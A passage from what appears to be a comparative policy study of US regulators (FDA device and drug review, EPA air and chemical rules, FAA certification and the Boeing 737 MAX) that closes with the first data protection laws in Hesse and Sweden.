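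AI has since strained the process in a different way, because a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new notice and developers keep retraining their software. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts more than 1,250 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology. For devices that will change after release, the agency now accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes what it expects to change and how it will test the result. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that stay within the plan need no new submission. Congress and the FDA have thus accommodated software while keeping the existing routes.

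In 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre wrote that the basic structure of the 1976 law "has served the nation well for five decades" (Tarver, *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*). 510(k) is still the main route to the US market, as Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*.

### Drug review at the same agency

Drug review began with a rule similar to the original 510(k). In 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to send the FDA safety information on each new drug. If the agency found no problem within 60 days, the company could sell it. But reviewers had to consider whether the drug itself was safe, while under the later device law they considered whether one product resembled another.

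The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA reviewers were judging whether drugs were effective long before the law required it. Safety was hard to judge separately from effectiveness, because a side effect that is tolerable in a drug that cures a serious disease is unacceptable in one that does nothing. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required proof of effectiveness and explicit FDA approval before a drug could be sold. If Carpenter is right, the effectiveness requirement gave legal force to a standard that reviewers already had some practice applying.

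This supports the view that good definitions come from experience, but not the view that regulators should gain expertise before they get legal powers. Drug reviewers gained their expertise by using a limited legal power for 24 years. Drugs are also more alike than devices, which makes a single standard easier to apply, and thalidomide gave Congress a reason to choose a strict one.

The FDA's handling of old products shows how much it mattered what the law required the agency to decide. The FDA faced about 8,000 applications for drugs from before 1962 and about 8,000 devices from before 1976. The drug law required it to judge whether the old drugs worked, and by 2010 it had settled all but 20 cases. For class I and II devices, the 1976 law required the agency only to sort them by type, and the FDA never systematically reviewed whether each one was safe and effective.

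## Do exemptions for existing products become permanent? Air pollution and chemicals at the EPA

Most of the medical devices on sale in 1976 never went through full review. Two environmental laws of the same decade also exempted what already existed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 held new power plants, but not old ones, to national standards. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let about 62,000 chemicals stay in use unless the government could prove that they posed an unreasonable risk. The EPA administers both laws, so it is harder to attribute differences in their results to how the agency began or who led it, although each law has its own staff and budget.

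### What the EPA inherited

President Nixon created the EPA in December 1970 by combining 15 programmes from five agencies. It began with 5,800 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion (EPA, 1990). It also took over 84 sites, half of them laboratories, and at first mainly gave technical assistance (Wikipedia, *United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Nixon promised Congress that the new agency would be able to study a pollutant wherever it appeared, not just in air or water (EPA, *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970*, 1970).

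The EPA inherited much more knowledge of air pollution than of industrial chemicals. Congress had passed the first federal air pollution law in 1955, and federal exhaust limits had applied to cars since the 1968 models. Government scientists had also published reviews of how the main air pollutants affect health over the previous two years. The agency took over a pesticide programme, but no comparable programme for industrial chemicals in general.

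### Deadlines for the air and for cars

Nixon signed the Clean Air Act amendments on 31 December, when the EPA was four weeks old. They gave the agency 30 days to propose national limits on the main air pollutants and 90 more to make them final. States then had nine months to write plans for meeting the limits, and the EPA had four months to approve or reject the plans. The air was supposed to be safe to breathe three years after approval, in mid-1975. Private citizens could sue the agency if it failed to do something the Act required.

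The EPA published its limits on time, in April 1971, which would have been very difficult without the scientific reviews it had inherited. The states did less well, and many cities still had unhealthy air in 1975. In 1977 Congress gave the states until 1982 to meet the limits, or until 1987 for the worst smog and carbon monoxide.

The Act also required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% in their 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% in their 1976 models. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), it was unclear in 1970 how they could do this, and the Act let them use any technology. Lawyers call such a rule technology-forcing. A company that sold cars without an EPA certificate risked a fine of up to $10,000 per car.

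William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, could postpone the 1975 standards by one year, but only for companies that had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that the technology was not available. Five manufacturers applied, and Ruckelshaus refused them in 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not adequately defended its forecast of what the technology could do. In EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California.

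In 1975 almost all carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which use a metal catalyst to turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA had already used its new powers over fuel to make large filling stations sell unleaded petrol. Congress and the agency postponed the full standards several more times. The 90% cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide arrived with the 1980 and 1981 models, five or six years late. Congress settled for a cut of about 75% in nitrogen oxides in 1981, which manufacturers met with an improved converter. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that new car prices did not seem to reflect the full cost of this equipment and that the rules had only a minor effect on sales. New cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026).

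This is the best evidence that demanding powers can create capacity, but most of the new capacity belonged to the carmakers. Inventors had been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s, and the deadline gave manufacturers a reason to make them reliable enough to sell. The EPA also had engineers who could question what manufacturers told it. *Engineering the Environment* (Lee, 2013) studies these engineers' work on the converter and on equipment for power plants. California's stricter standards helped too. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues) describes vast improvements in air quality since 1970, but notes that nobody has yet rigorously evaluated the Act's specific technology requirements.

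### Why old power plants stayed open

The Act required the EPA to set emission standards for new power plants. It left existing plants to the states, which only had to bring the local air within national limits. Some did this by letting plants build taller chimneys, which carried the sulphur dioxide elsewhere. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a published discussion of a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, traces the exemption to political compromises. Many people also expected old plants to wear out and close within a few decades.

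The exemption for existing plants gave owners a reason to keep them open longer. Suppose an old plant produces electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour, and this cost rises by $0.50 each year. A new plant would cost $30 per megawatt-hour, including construction. The owner replaces the old plant after 20 years, when the two costs are equal. Now suppose new plants must have scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas and add $6 per megawatt-hour. The new plant costs $36, so the owner waits 32 years. If old plants needed scrubbers too, both would cost $6 more and the owner would still replace the old one after 20 years.

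The delay therefore comes from treating old and new plants differently, and it grows as the standard for new plants gets stricter. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* points out that pollution can even be higher than it would have been with no rule. This need not happen, because some of the new plants companies decide not to build would also have burned coal.

Owners could also avoid the standards by rebuilding an old plant piece by piece. In 1977 Congress tried to prevent this with New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large plant or modifies one in a way that significantly increases its emissions. The plant must then use the best available pollution controls, or reach the lowest achievable emission rate if local air pollution already exceeds national limits. Equitable Growth (2016) credits these requirements with making scrubbers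 that remove about 90% of the sulphur commercially viable.

Routine maintenance did not count as a modification, and the EPA interpreted that exception broadly, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Many old plants ran far beyond their normal lifespan. The Clinton administration began a serious effort to prosecute illegal upgrades only in the late 1990s. What counts as a modification is still disputed. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's test against a challenge by environmental groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

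*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used differences between states' sulphur rules to estimate the exemption's effect, and found that it made old boilers less likely to retire. An earlier draft estimated that exempt boilers were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year, ran for about 800 more hours annually, and would have emitted a third less under the same rules as new ones.

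An effect of 1.5 percentage points a year accumulates. If 3% of boilers would have closed each year without it, 54 out of 100 would still be running after twenty years. If the effect cut that rate to 1.5%, 74 would still be running.

New Source Review may also have discouraged owners from improving old plants, since they could lose their exemption by doing so. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of prosecution reduced investment in coal plants, but no discernible effect on the plants' running costs or fuel efficiency. The exemption seems to have done more harm by keeping old plants open than by making them less efficient.

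Congress and the EPA found other ways to regulate these plants. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which covered old plants as well as new ones. Aldy and colleagues conclude that such markets have cut emissions further and more cheaply than conventional rules. The EPA later limited pollution that crosses state borders and set standards for mercury. Power plants' mercury emissions halved between 2004 and 2014. The government never repealed the original exemption, and it took twenty years to start adding new rules beside it, a process Mahoney and Thelen would call layering.

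### Sixty-two thousand existing chemicals

TSCA required companies to notify the EPA 90 days before they began making a new chemical, much as the device law of the same year did for new devices. To know which chemicals were new, the agency first had to list the old ones. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the agency had to work out procedures for naming and identifying more than 60,000 substances. About 62,000 were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Companies could keep making all of them unless the EPA intervened.

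To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the law did not define. The agency needed substantial evidence and had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that the threshold was very high because they had to prove that the benefits to society outweighed the costs.

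The EPA also had trouble getting evidence, because it needed information about an existing chemical before it could demand more. It could not make companies test a chemical until it had found that the chemical might be dangerous, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was high. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005), summarising another GAO report, noted that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2% of them. The agency came to rely on voluntary programmes instead.

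The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy the burden of proof was. Asbestos causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, and in 1989, after years of work, the EPA ordered companies to phase out almost all products that contained it. Asbestos companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule. The judges held that the agency had not properly assessed milder restrictions before choosing a ban. They also objected that, for some products, companies would have spent $200–300 million to prevent about seven deaths.

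Researchers understood the dangers of asbestos better than those of almost any other chemical, so a shortage of scientists cannot explain this defeat. GAO found that from 1976 to 2009 the EPA issued rules to control only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. These included asbestos, despite the court's ruling, and PCBs, oily liquids used in electrical equipment, which the Act itself required the agency to phase out. The EPA restricted no other existing chemicals before Congress changed the law in 2016.

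The European Union, by contrast, required companies from 2007 to register existing chemicals as well as new ones and to provide data on their hazards, with deadlines that ran until 2018. GAO had also repeatedly advised Congress to reduce the EPA's burden of proof. Because Congress had a known alternative and years of expert advice to change course, TSCA is a stronger example of lock-in than the FDA's equivalence test. However, the European approach also had serious faults, since many registrations lacked required data.

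### Ten years after the reform

Under the 2016 reform, the EPA does not consider costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but it still considers them when it chooses a restriction. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome one, and it can order tests more easily. Congress also set deadlines for reviewing chemicals and writing rules, and let the agency charge companies higher fees. Companies must now wait for the EPA's formal judgement before they can make a new chemical.

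The EPA started with ten existing chemicals. In 2023 GAO reported that the agency had completed the first step, deciding what each review would cover, on time for all ten, but had missed every later deadline except one. GAO attributed part of the delay to poor workforce planning and difficulty recruiting. Even so, by the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final rules on five of the ten, as many existing chemicals as it had regulated in the previous forty years.

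Progress since then has been slow. A court settlement requires the EPA to complete eleven more reviews in 2026. By the middle of the year, it had finished one and published full drafts of only three of the ten due by 31 December, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The agency was also late with rules from the first group. It completed its review of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, so a final rule was due by August 2022, but the rule was still not ready in mid-2026.

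Funding for the EPA's work on TSCA is also uncertain. In April 2026 the administration planned to cut about 61 full-time posts from it. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that the agency's power to collect fees would have expired at the end of September if Congress had not extended it in a stopgap budget law. Officials have tried to speed up the delayed reviews, but *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reports criticism that the new approach cuts corners.

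Even if the EPA reviewed twenty chemicals every three years, it would need about 9,300 years to review the original 62,000. Many are harmless or hardly used, so they don't need a full review. But the agency has to choose which chemicals to examine, and companies can keep selling the rest in the meantime.

In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down one of the five new rules. The rule had banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and set strict exposure limits for the others (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court held that the EPA should have judged the risk of each use separately, and that it had too little evidence for its assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment. In 2020 an EPA review had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

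TSCA's requirement of substantial evidence is stricter than the usual test for agency rules, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026). Congress wrote it in 1976 and kept it in 2016. It has now helped to defeat two major restrictions in the same court, 35 years apart. Politics may have contributed to the second defeat, because the Trump administration had stopped defending two of the EPA's positions in the case (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). The requirement can also be used against an agency that does too little. In May 2026 another appeals court found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to regulate some releases of a flame retardant.

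Asbestos returned to the Fifth Circuit that November. The EPA had banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial type, in 2024. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed every challenge because none of the companies, unions or health groups had established their right to sue. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, Gelman (2026) calls the 2024 rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The court did not decide whether the EPA's evidence was sufficient to support the ban, and the agency still has no rule for the asbestos already in buildings.

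Congress may rewrite the law again. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners have urged the Senate not to weaken it.

### Why cars changed faster than chemicals

The exemptions had different results because the exempt products last for different lengths of time. The 1970 car standards spared every car already on the road, but most of those cars were scrapped within about fifteen years, which ended their exemption. Power plants can run for sixty years if their owners keep repairing them, and the exemption made repairs more attractive. A chemical formula never wears out, so its exemption lasts until the government acts or customers stop buying the chemical.

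The burden of proof made more difference. A carmaker needed a certificate before it could sell a new model, and had to show that the technology was unavailable if it wanted more time. With existing chemicals, the EPA had to prove its case while sales continued. New chemicals have been treated more like cars since 2016, so the shortage of staff delays their sale. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically met its 90-day limit for reviewing them less than 10% of the time. By June 2026 it had 571 submissions waiting. Companies can continue to sell old chemicals during these delays, even if the new ones are safer. This favours old products much as the exemption for coal plants did.

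Both laws now have deadlines that outsiders can enforce in court, but the deadlines apply to different parties. The car deadline applied to manufacturers, who risked losing sales. TSCA's main deadlines apply to the EPA, and when it misses one, manufacturers usually benefit from the delay, although states also gain more freedom to regulate. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that a missed deadline allowed states to act on more than a dozen chemicals. The record since 2016 also only weakly supports the argument that duties attract staff, since the EPA gained many new duties and still did not get enough people.

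The order in which the EPA gained expertise and powers explains less. The agency knew more about air pollution than about chemicals when it received its main powers over each, which fits the case for building capacity first. But Congress regulated cars and power plants in the same Act, and the same agency enforced both sets of rules, yet old plants stayed exempt for decades while new cars became much cleaner. The EPA also had decades to build expertise on chemicals, but it regulated few of them until Congress changed what it had to prove.

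Order may still have mattered for the burden of proof. Congress set the burden for restricting chemicals before the EPA had tried to restrict any under the law, and kept part of it forty years later, after it had caused trouble in court. More experience might have led to better wording, but the chemical industry would still have had good reason to want a heavy burden.

Political strength cannot be the whole explanation either, because carmakers were at least as powerful as chemical companies in the 1970s. They used that power to win repeated delays, but each delay ended on a set date, so they had to keep working on cleaner engines. Owners of old power plants and makers of old chemicals had no such deadline.

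## Does a regulator short of engineers come to depend on industry? Aircraft certification

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States must first show the government that the design meets federal standards. Carmakers bear the same burden of proof, and for car emissions it worked well. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do most of the checking on its behalf. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

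A regulator delegates when it lets private people or firms carry out its checks. People who favor building technical capacity first predict that a regulator with powers but few engineers will delegate heavily, and keep doing so after it can afford engineers. US aviation regulation is a hundred years old, long enough to test that prediction.

### Powers and borrowed staff

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 let the Secretary of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. According to the FAA's account of its origins, industry leaders had urged Congress to act because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal help. The secretary, Herbert Hoover, wanted existing parts of the department to do the work. The Bureau of Lighthouses organised the airways, the Bureau of Standards did the research and the Coast and Geodetic Survey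 drew the maps.

The government already had some aeronautical experts at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight since 1915 but did not certify aircraft. Hoover's new Aeronautics Branch issued its first rules in December 1926. In February 1927 it delegated the medical examination of pilots to 57 private doctors, a month before it issued its first type certificate, the document that approves an aircraft's design.

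In 1938 Congress moved aviation oversight to an independent authority, which also gained control over airline fares and routes. According to an FAA chronology, Congress considered how to involve private individuals in certification. In 1940 the government authorised the first company engineers to approve designs. President Roosevelt split the authority that year, so that one body wrote the safety rules and another, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, applied them. Congress clarified the law on delegation in 1950, partly because the government needed private expertise to keep up with the industry.

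Congress reunited the two jobs in 1958 after several mid-air collisions, one of which killed 128 people over the Grand Canyon. The new FAA inherited the Civil Aeronautics Administration's staff. It could write safety rules, certify aircraft and airlines, and delegate certification work as it saw fit. US airlines were just starting to fly jets, so staff who had mostly worked on propeller aircraft had to judge a new technology.

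### Promoting the industry it regulated

The 1926 Act directed the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce, and the 1958 Act directed the FAA both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety. These duties conflict when a safety rule would cost airlines money or delay a new aircraft. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with the airline. Later that year Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the agency's highest priority, though the law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

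The change did not reduce delegation. Nine years later the FAA adopted its broadest delegation scheme yet, so the old wording is unlikely to explain much of what followed.

### From doctors to company units

In 1956 the government began to authorise whole manufacturers as well as individual engineers. It later did the same for firms that modify or repair aircraft. According to the FAA's chronology, officials justified each expansion in much the same way, arguing that private people would be quicker, the government would spend less, and FAA staff would have more time for other safety work.

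Congressman Jack Brooks criticised delegation in 1973, saying, "It appears the regulated are regulating themselves." The head of the FAA replied that the law recognised a practical need for the industry's technical skills. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the problems it had seen were mostly isolated, and came from how the FAA ran delegation more than from delegation itself.

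The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced the older company schemes with a single, wider one. The FAA wanted its own staff to concentrate on "the most safety-critical matters". It had previously appointed individual engineers at Boeing to approve designs, and each of them dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under the new scheme, the FAA authorised the company, and Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 representatives.

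Boeing's managers and advisers now filtered the questions that reached the FAA. This saved the agency time but reduced the number of conversations in which an engineer might mention a worry. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

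By 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. There were about 62 Boeing representatives for each engineer, and the engineers also had certification work of their own.

### An airliner approved in 1967

A manufacturer that changes an approved design can ask for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Each change, and every part of the aircraft it affects, must normally meet current standards, while the rest of the aircraft can meet older ones. The company can ask to use an older standard for a changed part if the current one would add little to safety or be impractical. These rules are stricter than the FDA's equivalence test for medical devices, but they have a similar weakness because reviewers tend to look at one change at a time.

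The FAA first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967 and approved its twelfth derivative, the 737 MAX, in March 2017. Boeing and the FAA listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous generation. In 2012 the FAA decided that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so Boeing needed exceptions wherever it wanted to keep an older standard for a part it had changed.

One exception allowed the MAX to go without a central alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. New types of airliner have commonly had one since 1982. In June 2012 Boeing employees planned to argue that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical, and wanted the finance department's advice on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. The older cockpit lasted because airlines already had many pilots trained on it, and Boeing expected a new one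 to add considerably to training.

It is unclear whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer. A committee appointed by the transport secretary asked a range of experts, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features. But Boeing's 787 was an entirely new type, and regulators still grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires.

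The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had followed its rule for changed products. The team found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft, including its pilots.

### What the FAA did not know

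The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This tended to raise the nose in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

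MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The FAA left most of the MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents that covered MCAS.

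Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing, Boeing extended the system to low speeds and made it more aggressive, but did not update the certification plans to describe these changes. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

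Some of Boeing's representatives knew more than they told the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative approved this.
- In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew about this test.
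- In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments but concluded that no requirement had been broken.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the representatives did not pass on the simulator result because no rule required them to. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct more than twice as much.

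*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### Too few engineers, or engineers overruled

A shortage of engineers explains part of this failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a lack of resources may have left too few FAA specialists working on the MAX, and that some of them knew little about its key technical features. But Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and left out important details. More engineers might have asked better questions, but they would still have depended on Boeing for information about the system.

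FAA managers also overruled the engineers they had. The House committee found that managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that pressure from industry or other outsiders got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to a "knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of staff in the FAA's wider safety organisation replied, so the survey may overstate the discontent.

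Boeing's representatives were also under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The pressure continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. These findings are hard to dismiss as partisan because Democrats ran the House investigation and Republicans ran the Senate one.

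### Investigators outside the regulator

A regulator that investigates the crash of an aircraft it approved may have to blame itself. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee criticised the department's navigation aids. A 1938 law set up a separate board to investigate accidents, but two years later Roosevelt gave its work to the body that wrote the safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board took over investigations in 1967, and a 1974 law made it independent of the transport department.

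The board can collect evidence and employs its own experts, but it cannot order anyone to change an aircraft. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the design. The FAA left the repairs to a voluntary programme run by the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA was therefore deferring to manufacturers on important safety questions three decades before it let Boeing choose its own representatives.

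An independent investigator can still make a regulator's mistakes public. Six months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the FAA for not requiring manufacturers to use validated methods to test how pilots respond to failures.

### Reform and a missing panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which fixed many of the faults that the investigations had found but kept delegation. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about new systems. The FAA must approve each person a company chooses to certify aircraft on the agency's behalf, and it can fine companies that interfere with these representatives' work. The representatives can also speak directly to FAA staff. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical new system, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions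 about how pilots will respond.

Parts of the reform are unfinished. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021, but two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule for changed products.

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that poor FAA enforcement and audits had contributed. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025, and production reached 47 a month in the summer of 2026 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

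Every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, in addition to the type certificate for its design. The FAA took over this final check from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It therefore certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft itself, but did not catch the missing bolts. Government inspectors who see only the finished aircraft may miss a mistake made weeks earlier and hidden behind a cabin wall.

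From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued these certificates in alternate weeks. Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that over eight months the FAA saw comparable results whoever did the work. In July 2026 it gave the task back to Boeing. The comparison is useful, but Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching and may be less careful later. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, when the missing bolts would have been easier to find.

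### What delegation made possible

Flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating more. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. This period of few deaths ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington and killed 67 people, but neither aircraft's certification was the main issue.

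These figures leave out both MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign. They also reflect better pilot training, navigation and accident investigation, so they cannot show how much delegation helped. Still, they count against the idea that heavy delegation makes an industry dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate and that delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays closely involved.

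Delegation also gives a regulator access to people who know a particular aircraft better than any government engineer could. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives one for one would have enlarged the FAA's safety organisation of about 7,100 people by a fifth to cover a single company. The stronger argument for delegation is that the FAA can leave routine work to manufacturers and examine whatever is new. The FAA intended to do this with the MAX, but it delegated much of the work on MCAS, a system the international reviewers thought it should have treated as novel.

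### Founding order or later choices

The 1926 sequence probably made delegation seem normal. The government had the power to certify aircraft before it had the staff, and it turned to private doctors within nine months. But the early shortage does not seem to have been the main cause of delegation, because the government delegated more as it hired engineers. Company engineers gained authority after 14 years and whole companies after 30, and the FAA let companies manage their own representatives only in 2005.

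Later political choices explain these steps better. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing adviser jointly chaired the committee that followed, and its recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. In 2015 the inspector general found that the agency still had no sound way to work out how many people it needed to oversee these companies. Boeing's share of MAX tasks rose from 32% to 87% in about three years, and the founding order cannot explain that rise.

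Foreign experience supports the same conclusion. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, although they did not all begin as the American one did. In every country, manufacturers know their own aircraft best and governments want to save money.

Once a regulator delegates heavily, though, stopping may be harder. The international reviewers suggested that some FAA engineers had been too little involved in certifying the MAX to understand it well enough to judge it. Engineers who do not do the work lose the ability to do it, which gives managers another reason to delegate. The FAA could take back final inspections within months because it had inspectors who knew how to do them. Taking back approval of flight-control software would require specialists the agency has struggled to recruit and keep.

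The 737's cockpit is a clearer case of an early choice that has become expensive to reverse. The 2020 law barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and argued that pilots would be less safe if they had to switch between different 737 cockpits. Congress exempted both versions, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Ostrower reported in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* in October 2026 that the larger of the two could win approval within about a week. Airlines and Boeing kept the old cockpit because they had invested so much in it. The regulator's inexperience is a poor explanation, since the FAA was nine years old when it certified the first 737 and its predecessors had certified aircraft for three decades before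 it was founded.

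## Can strong legal powers make up for thin staff? Data protection authorities

The FAA dealt with its shortage of engineers by letting manufacturers approve much of their own work. Data protection authorities, which oversee how governments and companies use personal information, have also been short of staff for much of their history, but some have had strong powers. Sweden's authority could refuse permission for almost any computer file on individuals. Since 2018, authorities in the European Union (EU) have been able to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

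### Hesse and Sweden

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970. The law was a response to the growing automation of data processing, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*. It created a commissioner, elected by the state parliament, to monitor compliance. The commissioner could investigate and report on the state's own computer systems but could not forbid a project.

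Even the purpose of such a law was unsettled. Seidel writes in *50th Anniversary of Data Protection* that the Hesse Act treated data protection as protecting the data itself, through measures such as backups. Seidel claims to have proposed, before the Act passed, that the law protect people's privacy instead, and so is not a neutral source.

Sweden went much further in 1973. Anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on individuals first needed a permit from a new Data Inspection Board, unless the government or parliament had set up the file. The board had to judge whether the file might intrude unduly on people's privacy. It considered what the file would contain, where the information would come from and how the people listed were likely to feel about it. When the board granted a permit, it also set the file's purpose and could add conditions.

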